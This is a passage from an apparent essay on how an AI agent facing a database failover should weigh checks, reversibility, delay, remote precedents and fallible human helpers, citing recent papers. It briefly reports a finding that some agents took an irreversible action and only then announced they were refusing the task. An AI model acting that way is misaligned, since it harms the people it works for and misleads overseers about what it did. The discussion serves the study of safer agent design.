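Checking first is better than failing over immediately when the chance of data loss exceeds 2%, which is the harm from the delay divided by the harm from losing the data. Freezing without a check is justified only above 10%. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Grant and Quiggin note that Gollier, Jullien and Treich defended the precautionary principle on these grounds in 2000.

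A less reliable check is still useful. If it misses one danger in ten, checking first is better when the chance of data loss is above 2.2%. But if that chance is 57%, a clean result lowers it only to 12%, and the agent should still keep writes frozen.

Once the agent has ruled out failing over as too dangerous, a test that distinguishes the models can also be worthwhile. Sending a message between two machines couldn't change the choice when failing over was best under both models, but now it can help the agent choose between restarting and freezing. If the message doesn't get through, the probability of a disk fault falls from 67% to 10%, and restarting has an expected utility of +2.6. The message fails 35% of the time, so the test is worth up to 1.6.

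Checks can have side effects. A long query on an overloaded database may make the overload worse. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that in earlier studies of agents gathering information, a check could use up time, money or effort, but never remove an option. It also mentions evidence that language models spend resources on checks that can't change their decision.

An agent should generally try reversible actions first. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by how far one can undo their effects on the outside world. Reading a replica's delay has no effects to undo. At the other extreme, compensating for an action is impossible or impractical. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the agent's tools that designers can know in advance. In the database example, however, the same failover command is reversible if the replica is up to date but can destroy data if the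 replica is behind.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains an agent to choose between acting, gathering evidence, asking for clarification and calling a person. During training, the method copies the current state of a simulated task, tries each option from that state and continues the task. A second model learns to predict the chance of success, the cost and the chance of a critical error. The agent can learn from simulated disasters without harming anyone, but the second model's predictions may be poor for a failure unlike any in the simulations.

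*AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took an irreversible action and only then announced that they were refusing the task. A program outside the language model could prevent this by blocking such actions until the required checks are complete.

### When delay causes the disaster

Freezing writes looks safe partly because the example gives it a fixed utility of -2. Suppose its utility instead falls by 2 for every ten minutes the freeze lasts. If failing over has a 20% chance of losing data, its expected utility is -12.5, so a freeze of more than about an hour is worse. If the chance is 57%, freezing remains better for more than four hours. An agent therefore needs to estimate when help will arrive.

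Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a hospital can't record a patient's allergy. An action that looks cautious may be the dangerous one, as at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency water to keep the system from overfilling and uncovered the core.

The best reply is to judge doing nothing by the same standard as any other act. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do this by comparing the log-odds of harm from acting with the log-odds of harm from abstaining. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 5% adds 1.65 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A limit of 1 on the increase would block the first act and allow the second, although the second raises the chance of harm by 10 percentage points and the first by only 4.

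This answers the objection as it applies to choosing an act, but it is less simple than a rule of always stopping. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Grant and Quiggin reply that their rule applies only when a secure option exists. This restriction keeps the rule from contradicting itself, but it means the agent can't use the rule in the hardest emergencies, where no option is secure. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee fails there too, because it assumes that abstaining is always safe.

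### When a remote precedent vetoes everything

A large memory may contain a disaster for almost every act. Suppose someone once froze writes on a very different system and permanently lost orders waiting to be saved, for a utility of -100. The worst-case rule gives this case full weight, even though its similarity is only 0.01. Freezing therefore scores -100 and restarting scores -20, so the agent restarts.

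The agent can avoid this by using the precedent to estimate the probability of another disaster. If the precedent has a similarity of 0.01 and the ordinary case has 0.4, the estimate is 2.4%. Freezing then has an expected utility of -4.4, still much better than the models' estimate of -11.7 for restarting.

This reply succeeds against the veto, but it brings back the similarity weights that the worst-case rule avoided. A strict similarity cutoff would also discard a remote disaster that turns out to have the same cause. It is safer to let a remote precedent prompt a check, which here means looking for unsaved data before freezing writes. If no quick check exists, the agent must rely on its estimate of the probability.

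### When helpers are slow or wrong

Most guarantees that involve a mentor show only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. Trained crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island both cut back the water, and an agent that learned from them could have done the same.

Cohen and Hutter's agent lets a mentor choose the action instead of asking the mentor to approve the agent's plan. They argue that a mentor may be trustworthy enough not to cause a complicated disaster, even if the mentor couldn't recognize the steps leading to it. This is a good reason to let an engineer take over, but a weaker one when the failure is novel, because the engineer may never have handled anything like it.

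People can also be slow, and Liaw and Plaut point out that it may be impractical to provide a human supervisor for every deployed system. *ReDAct* (2026) has a smaller language model turn to a larger one when it is uncertain. This can save time, but the larger model may be missing the same facts about the database, and the smaller model will not ask for help when it is confidently wrong.

The agent can treat a fallible helper like a fallible test. An engineer who approves one in ten dangerous failovers is as useful as a test that misses one in ten, if both take equally long. The agent should send the engineer the incident report about the earlier data loss, because a correct warning is useless if the person making the decision never sees it, as happened with Dunn's memo.

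### What a cautious agent doesn't learn

An agent that freezes writes doesn't learn what failing over would have done. After 20 such incidents, it would have 20 more cases of freezing and no new cases of failing over, so it might keep freezing writes long after engineers had fixed the cause of the data loss.

Ebtekar and Cohen reply by letting mentors explore. At step *t*, a mentor starts a period of control with probability *t*^(-1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. The agent learns from what the mentor does without trying dangerous acts itself. This works for situations that occur often, but randomly timed mentoring will mostly happen during routine operation, so it may teach the agent very little about rare failures.

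It would help more to record what the engineer did after each freeze and what resulted. Once engineers know the cause, they can also recreate the incident on a copy of the database and try the actions the agent avoided. The agent can store each result as a hypothetical case, labeled as a test because the copy may differ from the original. The agent can learn a lot this way about a failure that happens again, but not in time for the first occurrence.
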